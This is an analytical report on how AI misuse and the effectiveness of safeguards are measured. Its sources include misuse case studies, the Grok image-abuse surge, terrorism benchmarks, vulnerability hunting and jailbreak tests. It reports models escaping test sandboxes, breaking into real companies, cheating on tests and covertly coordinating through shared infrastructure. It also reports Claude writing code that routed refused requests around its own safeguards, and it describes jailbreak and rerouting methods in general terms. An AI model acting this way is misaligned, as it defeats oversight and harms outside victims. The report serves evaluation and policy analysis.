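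The blocked grant application concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, build them into live virus, and select for the most harmful versions in animals. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Their requests came through a platform that disguised its users' location, because Anthropic does not offer its service in their region. The platform's developers had noticed that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

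Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and soon had a stricter version of the fallback. Before each release, an automated test sent the platform prompts that Claude would normally reject, and the release failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a way to avoid excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

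This is strong evidence of displacement. Once the rerouting worked, Anthropic's classifiers would have received fewer dangerous requests from these scientists, and someone looking only at Anthropic's data might have thought the scientists had given up. The safeguards kept Claude from helping with the most dangerous parts. How much the safeguards reduced the overall risk depends on the quality of the competitor's answers, which Anthropic's records can't show.

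In the second case, a researcher in another unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about highly pathogenic bird flu over several weeks. The research plan included engineering mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and to airborne spread. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic said this was because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. It judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical, though it also contributed somewhat to study design and data analysis, and that a more capable model would have helped much more.

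The small uplift is evidence about Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 and shouldn't be used to estimate how much Anthropic's best models could help the same person. Anthropic says its own tests show that Fable 5, which was not yet out when the company found this case, could give a malicious user biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else. The case supports the explanation that the uplift was small because safeguards blocked the researcher from using stronger models for this work. A log of the researcher's failed attempts on those models would strengthen that explanation, since someone might also choose a small model because it is cheap or familiar.

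In the third case, safeguards did not block a reseller's customer from using Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistics. The proposed project would identify viral genes that shut down part of the immune response and confirm that deleting one of them makes the virus less harmful in mice. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

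No harm followed here, probably because the scientists only wanted to do research or because the research has barely begun. A weak model or a blocked request cannot be the reason. A laboratory that already works with live orthopoxviruses could have written the application without AI, so the model may only have saved it weeks of work. Using Fable 5 might have led to the same result, because by August its filter passed virology requests to Opus 5, the model that wrote this application.

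The other two cases involved toxins. One researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and design new ones, mainly as painkillers. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that filters alone cannot distinguish good uses from bad in such work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

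The ABC News headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) therefore fits the first two cases much better than the last three, in which Anthropic acted only after Claude had helped.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's work on biological policy, finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse attempts described in the report. He argues that the risks remain manageable "precisely because" companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards, detection and transparency.

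Stiefel is right that the report establishes that people try to use AI for risky purposes. His point about detection is weaker, because a company can only publish the cases it detected, so the report can't show what share of misuse Anthropic caught. Disruption did not always last, as the chikungunya platform shows. Anthropic also admits that its safeguards worked unevenly in some surveillance cases. In one, Claude refused a request from a user linked to Chinese local security services, but after further prompting it helped produce guidance naming ten private citizens for "control".

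The bird flu case is the best support for Stiefel's view, because the safeguards seem to have kept a capable person from getting more than weak help. But showing that they kept the risk manageable would also require evidence that at least one of these projects would otherwise have led to serious harm. Anthropic does not claim that, and it says the cases are not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

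### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show what is typical, so a larger sample is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each account did and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

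More than two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Guru and colleagues suggest that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than after they have broken in. Refusals could produce the same pattern if Claude writes harmless-looking code more readily than it helps someone move through a stranger's network. Attackers might also use another tool for the later steps.

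The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can get a substantial score without any known victim. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

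The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This rise is hard to interpret because of how the accounts were selected. From the accounts Anthropic had investigated and banned, Guru and colleagues chose ones with enough detail to map their techniques. That probably favours people who used Claude a lot and revealed what they were doing. Careful attackers are likely to be missing, along with everyone Anthropic never caught.

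Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, it could explain all of it. Suppose the attackers don't change, and 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 20% of both groups in the first half, it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it catches 20% of the low-risk accounts and 50% of the higher-risk ones in the second half, it bans 200 and 250, and the higher-risk share rises to 56%.

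Some evidence suggests that the change is real. Between the two halves of the year, the accounts shifted from building tools towards work that usually requires access to a victim's network, such as listing its user accounts. But the same improvement in detection could affect those figures too. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques that high scorers use, so a repeat of the study might find a larger share of high scorers for that reason alone.

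The study is more useful as a lower limit on misuse, because its figures do not depend on how many attackers escaped notice. At least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement despite the safeguards, and 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Reports of no novel capabilities

In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Google drew reassuring conclusions from their own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Attackers mostly used ChatGPT to speed up work they already knew how to do, such as writing phishing emails in several languages and debugging malware.

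In the next sentence of the report, OpenAI says that the models consistently refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI meant this as further reassurance, but it weakens the first finding as evidence about what the models could do. If two models both refuse to write attacks, their records will look much the same even if only one of them could write a new kind of attack. The Russian-speaking malware developer, for example, was refused when asking directly and had to request harmless-looking pieces of code to assemble elsewhere, so OpenAI measured only the value of those pieces.

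"Novel" is also a demanding standard. OpenAI compared the help attackers got with what they could have found in public sources, so a tool that let one person do the work of ten would not count as novel. The finding depends on what OpenAI could see, and it could not see how attackers used the code.

Google's reports draw on both misuse of its Gemini models and investigations of break-ins. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new AI-enabled malware in real operations. The February edition (2026) still said that GTIG had not seen government-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. Both statements can be true, since new malware may not change the threat very much. But the February report also describes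 a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week, and Gemini refused when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. Here too, the lack of a breakthrough may be partly due to the model's refusals.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. It recognised the AI's work from the style of the code and did not think the attacker had used Gemini, so Gemini's logs would probably have contained no trace of the exploit's development. By September, CyberInsider had reported Google's finding that one criminal, using a team of AI agents, took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the same Google report, which describes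 criminals and states using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google's November 16 edition is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

The 2025 finding may still have been correct about that year's models, but a case from Anthropic's platform that autumn suggests that looking for new techniques was the wrong test. In November 2025, the company reported an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers had Claude Code carry out much of the operation by itself. The campaign used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. It was new in that the model linked ordinary techniques into a long attack and decided what to do next. An analyst checking each request for something unprecedented could easily have missed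 this.

A developer could check what its refusals hide by running a sample of the refused requests on a helpful-only model in a closed test. If experts found nothing in the answers that attackers could not get elsewhere, the evidence for the claim about novel capabilities would no longer depend on the refusals.

### Counting blocked requests

The number of requests a filter blocks is usually a poor measure of how much misuse people attempt, because malicious requests are rare and even an accurate filter blocks many innocent ones.

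Suppose a model has 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches and blocks 95% of the malicious sessions, but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 95 malicious sessions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so about 0.1% of the blocked sessions are malicious. The table shows how different changes affect the total.

| Situation | Malicious sessions blocked | Innocent sessions blocked | Total blocked | Malicious share of the total |
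|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 | 0.09% |
| False alarms fall by 85% | 95 | 15,000 | 15,095 | 0.63% |
| Attackers double | 190 | 99,998 | 100,188 | 0.19% |
| Filter catches only 80% of malicious sessions | 80 | 99,999 | 100,079 | 0.08% |

Doubling the number of attackers raises the total by less than 0.1%, too little to notice amid normal monthly variation. A serious decline in the filter's ability to catch attackers would also be lost in that variation. But cutting false alarms by 85% makes the total fall sharply, even though the attackers behave exactly as before.

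In August 2026, Fable 5's retrained biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Anthropic had made the launch version broad so that it could release the model sooner for other uses. The new classifier let through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. A chart that counted every fallback as attempted misuse would have overstated biological misuse in June and shown a large drop in August when the classifier changed.

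Checking a random sample of blocked sessions by hand is of limited help. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one malicious session on average, with a 39% chance of containing none. Running the blocked sessions through a second filter works better. If it also catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, about 90 malicious and 1,000 innocent sessions remain. About 8% of the remaining sessions are then malicious, which is a high enough share for investigators to start reading them.

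Counts of banned accounts have a similar flaw. In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, or secretly collecting a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic linked one of them, Moonshot, to a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, more than six times as many as in the year-long study of hackers. A total that included those accounts would reflect commercial copying more than attacks.

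Counting separate projects after investigating them is more informative. Anthropic did this for 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The true number may be higher, because the search could cover only traffic that Anthropic had kept and could connect to those institutions.

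## What happens where safeguards are weaker or lifted

Misuse reports describe what people did with models while the safeguards were on. To measure the safeguards' effect, a company would have to offer the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of users, with safeguards on for only one group. Investigators would have to trace harm equally well in both. At first, the groups would differ only in r, the share of attempts that the safeguards block, in the formula for observed harm, N(1 − r)cd. The number of attempts, N, might soon differ too, as people who kept getting refused gave up or borrowed an account from the other group.

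The experiment would also have to count harm done with other tools. Suppose the filters cut the harms done with the model from 50 a month to 5, and 30 of the other 45 are done with a rival's product instead. The company would record a fall of 90%, but the total would have fallen only from 50 to 35, or by 30%.

No company could responsibly lift a model's safeguards to see what happens if the possible harm is an epidemic. For other harms, events since December 2025 have provided some rough substitutes for that experiment.

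### Grok's image editing before and after the restrictions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to anyone who tags its account in a public thread on the social network X. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children.

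Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Using data from an analytics company, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, including Conger and colleagues for The New York Times and Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported the highest estimate, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by deepfake researcher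 Genevieve Oh.

| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
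| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Images posted that day | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

AI models did most of the sorting. Bouchaud used one of Google's models and checked 100 images by hand. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to classify each image as sexual or not, then reviewed a selection themselves.

The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 images an hour and the CCDH estimate at about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. The three estimates used different definitions and covered different days but agree to within a factor of two, so the scale of the problem isn't in doubt. The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes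 in judging age.

None of these figures is a count of people harmed. A swimsuit picture that somebody made of themselves would count in most of them.

X limited image generation to paying users around January 9. On January 14, it said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to below 10% on January 13 and 14.

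Grok's separate app and website still produced images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity, so the model was still capable of making them. The restrictions therefore account for some of the fall on X, but there are at least three reasons not to attribute all of it to them.

According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. This change in users could account for the whole fall in the share of images showing minimal attire, even without a filter. If that share had been only 10% among verified users all along, it would have been about 65% among other users in December, giving the overall average of 53%. The paywall could then have lowered the average just by removing those other users. Comparing verified users' images before and after the paywall would test this.

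Interest may also have faded. The number of images rose fourteenfold around New Year, and the known trigger was a celebrity's post, not a loosened safeguard. A craze that grows that fast can shrink fast too, especially once regulators and victims object. Any comparison that starts at the peak will make the next restriction look effective, whether or not it was.

Conger and colleagues found that after the mid-January change, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Some of the abuse probably also moved to Grok's app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Euronews, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. That share does not measure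 the volume of such material, and outsiders cannot count most people's private use of the app.

People who wanted such images could also use models other than Grok. In June 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Seven complied with a plain request to undress the person in a picture. The testers had generated the picture with AI so that no real person was involved.

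Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured what remained on X between February 19 and March 27. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and used an open-weight model to screen 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A human annotator then checked the 2,643 it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of those screened, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

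The figures of 53%, under 10% and 3% don't establish a steady decline, because Bouchaud counted every picture of someone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request to sexualise a real person. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether this abuse rose or fell. Their sample includes only conversations with an image, which leaves out every request that Grok refused, so it can't be used to estimate r. They also excluded 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed some of them. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would be about 5.8%.

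The users who remained were persistent. Nine accounts produced a fifth of the confirmed cases, and the 170 people responsible for more than one case produced over half. A paywall deters casual users much more than persistent ones. Many of the requests were also for small changes to clothing or pose, which a filter that checks only the text and not the photograph would classify as harmless.

Sexual deepfakes existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Fontana and colleagues note that making and spreading one used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a user could do all four with a single public reply. The surge is therefore evidence about the combined effect of weak safeguards, free access, effortless use and a huge audience. An equally permissive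 model that people had to download and run themselves might have caused a small fraction of the harm.

### The same terrorist requests to many models

Testers can remove the effect of changing fashions by sending the same requests to many models. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, did this for terrorism in a pilot published in July 2026 as *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. It sent almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models, most of them open-weight. Each request was in English and got one answer, with no follow-up and no attempt to get round a refusal.

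The benchmark measures whether a model helps and how far its answer goes beyond what a web search would easily find. About a third of the answers gave help beyond that level, which the organisation calls usable uplift. The models refused fully in 57% of answers. In another 15%, they began by refusing and then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening lines would have judged the models much safer than they were.

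When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The technical content stayed the same, so the difference can't be due to the models' knowledge.

Anthropic's closed model Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two open-weight models that someone had altered to stop them from refusing. The altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model is open or closed is not what separates the safer models from the less safe ones. The test included only four closed models, so the two groups' averages would be a poor basis for comparison. But the rankings show that an open-weight model can refuse as reliably as a closed one until someone alters it.

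A larger run in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored less than 90 out of 100 or gave a single full and specific answer on a subject involving mass casualties. This standard is so strict that a model that refused such requests 99.5% of the time would have a 63% chance of giving at least one complete answer and failing if the test included 200 of them. A pass is therefore reassuring, but a model that failed may have given one bad answer or hundreds.

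The headline failure rate also depends on which models the testers chose. Every altered model failed, so including more of them raises the rate even if the products most people use stay the same. For example, if 30 of 130 models were altered and 78 failed in all, the failure rate would be 60% overall but 48% among the unaltered models.

The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports the pair of results closest to the ideal comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before alteration and about 3 afterwards. The two versions share nearly all their training, so the difference must come almost entirely from refusals. Laboratory tests of altered models show the same pattern in other subjects.

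The comparison does not measure how much harm the refusals prevent. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and an answer can go beyond a quick web search without bringing anyone much closer to an attack. The benchmark also did not have people try to act on the advice, as a laboratory uplift trial does.

The benchmark also doesn't show who uses the altered models. In September 2026, the organisation found more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models, so anyone can get one. But apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups used the models it had tested. Cybercriminals have been quicker to adopt uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that criminals increasingly run malicious services on these models, over 11,000 of which it identified with the help of machine learning.

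Harm from altered models may be limited because the models are less capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. An attacker would have to choose between a leading closed model, which is more capable, and Kimi K3, which refuses less. If few serious attacks come from open-weight models, the reason may be that those models are weaker, not that safeguards make no difference.

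### What defenders found with the filters lifted

Differences in capability are much less of a problem when comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5, because the two models have the same weights. The companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, to search for flaws in important software.

Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), reported on security firm VulnCheck's critical review of the results. VulnCheck examined a public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws found by AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4% of the flaws had a fix.

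VulnCheck's criticism is mainly about the benefit to defenders, since an unrepaired flaw leaves users as exposed as before. It matters less for estimating capability. Maintainers changed their code to fix 217 of the flaws, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. The remaining 4,866 are harder to interpret, because a report may be a duplicate, trivial or wrong, or may not have been read yet. The AI's ability to write repairs isn't necessarily what limits the number of fixes. CSIS notes that systems in a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

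Fable 5's public record contains nothing like this, and its filters originally blocked even ordinary searches for flaws. Defenders ask openly for what they want, keep going until the model succeeds and report what they find, while attackers hide their purpose, get blocked and try not to leave a record. A model's success with vetted defenders can therefore reveal an ability that no amount of filtered public use would show.

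The Glasswing partners' results are closer to an upper limit on what a typical attacker could find with Mythos than to a forecast of what the public would do with it. The partners include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have expert staff and the source code of their own products. An outsider attacking the same products would usually have neither. A well-funded state, however, might do as well as the partners or better.

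Finding a flaw is also only the start of an attack. The attacker has to turn it into a working exploit, reach a target that runs the affected version, get past the target's other defences, steal or destroy something, and do all this before anyone notices. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of success, about 3% of flaws would lead to a successful attack. If attackers found the same 4,866 flaws before maintainers fixed them, that would still mean about 150 successful attacks. The risk from these flaws therefore depends heavily on how quickly maintainers can work through the reports.

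### Break-ins during safety tests

Some models have gone through all of these steps against real companies without being asked to attack them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they used a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves greater access rights, moved from system to system and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

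Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it said that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

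In these incidents, the models broke into companies that had not volunteered as targets and had their usual defences in place. This answers a common objection to hacking tests, that practice targets are easier than real ones. A practice network may have no staff watching it and may contain a flaw that its designers put there on purpose.

In the formula, a clean record may be due to a small N, the number of malicious users, because few people want to hack a hospital or a bank. In these incidents N was zero, and models still broke into real systems. A low count of attacks by the public is therefore poor evidence that such models could not carry one out.

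The safeguards that failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were the ones meant to keep the models off the internet. CSIS gives no details of the OpenAI models' refusal training or filters. Refusal training would have helped little in Anthropic's tests, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation, where hacking the target is a legitimate task. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Members of the public who gave Fable 5 the same task would also have had to get past its cybersecurity classifiers, so the incidents are better evidence of underlying risk than of residual risk.

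Companies disclosed the models' successful break-ins, but to estimate how often such models succeed, we would also need to know how many real systems they tried and failed to enter. The models may also have had more computing time than most criminals would pay for.

The OpenAI case also suggests that attacks by AI models are hard to detect. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks weeks before the break-in. OpenAI discovered this only after it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI ran these models on its own computers and could look at everything they did. A victim who sees only one end of an attack is much less likely to notice that an AI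 model was involved.

### Where the recorded harm is

Each comparison holds some things constant and lets others vary.

| Comparison | Capability | Price and users | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X before and after January's restrictions | Probably the same | Free and open to all, then limited to paying users | Good on X, poor in Grok's app and website |
| Llama 3.1 8B before and after alteration | Nearly the same | Testers only | Testers read every answer |
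| Mythos for partners and Fable for the public | The same weights | Vetted companies against the general public | Partners report flaws, attackers hide them |
| Models in accidental break-ins and models in public use | The same or similar | No malicious users against a few | Developers hold the records of their own tests |

The Llama pair isolates the effect of refusals best, but it measures the models' answers rather than harm. Only the Grok comparison measures harm to the public directly, but Grok's price and users also changed within days of the change to its filters. None of the four comparisons gives a reliable figure for the share of harm that safeguards prevent.

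Altered or permissive models do not account for most recorded cases of AI-assisted terrorism, though one might expect them to if weak safeguards were the main cause of harm. Tech Against Terrorism has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that in one of these cases, a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT, a mainstream closed product, to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The attack did not necessarily depend on that help, and better safeguards would not necessarily have prevented the deaths linked to these cases.

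Most recorded cases could involve protected models even if safeguards work well, because more people use those models and their misuse is easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 people planning violence turn to a popular hosted model, which helps 100 of them, and 20 turn to an altered model, which helps them all. If investigators use the provider's logs to trace half of the people the hosted model helped, but find only a tenth of those who ran the altered model on their own computers, they will record 50 cases against 2. The hosted model then appears in 25 times as many cases, although the altered model is ten times as likely to help someone who tries to misuse it.

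No hacking cases are recorded on the heavily filtered Fable, which fits the idea that harm is concentrated where safeguards are weaker, but Fable was also available for a much shorter time than the models that attackers used. The link between weak safeguards and harm is strongest for sexualised images, because Grok on X combined weak safeguards with a free product, a mass audience and publicly visible results. Altered language models on private computers have even weaker safeguards than Grok had, but they have few users and leave no public trace, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that they do little harm.

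## Tests of how well safeguards hold

Safeguards can explain a lack of observed harm only if they stop most of the people who try to misuse a model. Testers can check this by attacking the safeguards and recording how hard they are to get past. In July 2026, an automated toolkit broke the safeguards on one leading model for $58 but failed against two others. British government experts had already found ways past the safeguards on one of those two, often within hours.

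### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's screening system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in one test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in another. OpenAI made these sets deliberately difficult, so the system may catch a larger share of the crude requests most users would send, though it may catch a smaller share from someone who has studied how it works.

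The model's own refusals add another layer of protection. In a separate test on severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, gave an unsafe answer 5.7% of the time. If the two layers failed independently at these rates, both would fail about 0.3% of the time (0.057 × 0.052). OpenAI trains them separately to make shared weaknesses less likely. But a request that looks innocent enough to get past one layer may well get past the other, so the combined failure rate against a skilled attacker could be much higher.

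A filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful request, so testers also measure how often safeguards block harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. Both rates are needed to judge the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrongful refusals of harmless biology prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, but unsafe answers to severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

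Results also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions it should not follow, succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a test with a single try would have made the same defence look about 93% effective.

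Test results also depend on where the attacks come from. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a similar set of tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

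Because attackers adapt, many testers measure the time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the attacker's costs would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

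If an attack takes 50 steps and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all 50 get through on the first try is about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry blocked steps needs only about 56 requests on average to complete all 50. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if a block has lasting consequences, such as a ban or the loss of earlier work.

A universal jailbreak removes even that obstacle. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With blocking on, the same jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, that jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

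### The UK institute's findings

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a newly developed jailbreak. This is the source of the widely repeated 40-fold increase in the time required. The UK government described it as an improvement "between model generations", but the figure comes from two models tested on one subject.

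*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them.

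Seven hours of work would not stop a skilled person who is prepared to spend months on a plot. The institute expects novices to need far longer, although the test did not measure this. Its experts can also have advantages that attackers lack. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave them helpful-only models, let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and switched off some of its enforcement. But there may be many attackers, and only one has to find a jailbreak and share it.

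In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for the jailbreaks, hours of expert work are a poor measure of the resources an attacker needs.

The institute then tested GPT-5.6 before its July release. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and the classifiers' decisions as they happened, none of which a real attacker would see. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

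### Fable 5's tests and the price of a jailbreak

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak. Other outside testers had also found no universal jailbreak that worked on long tasks, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

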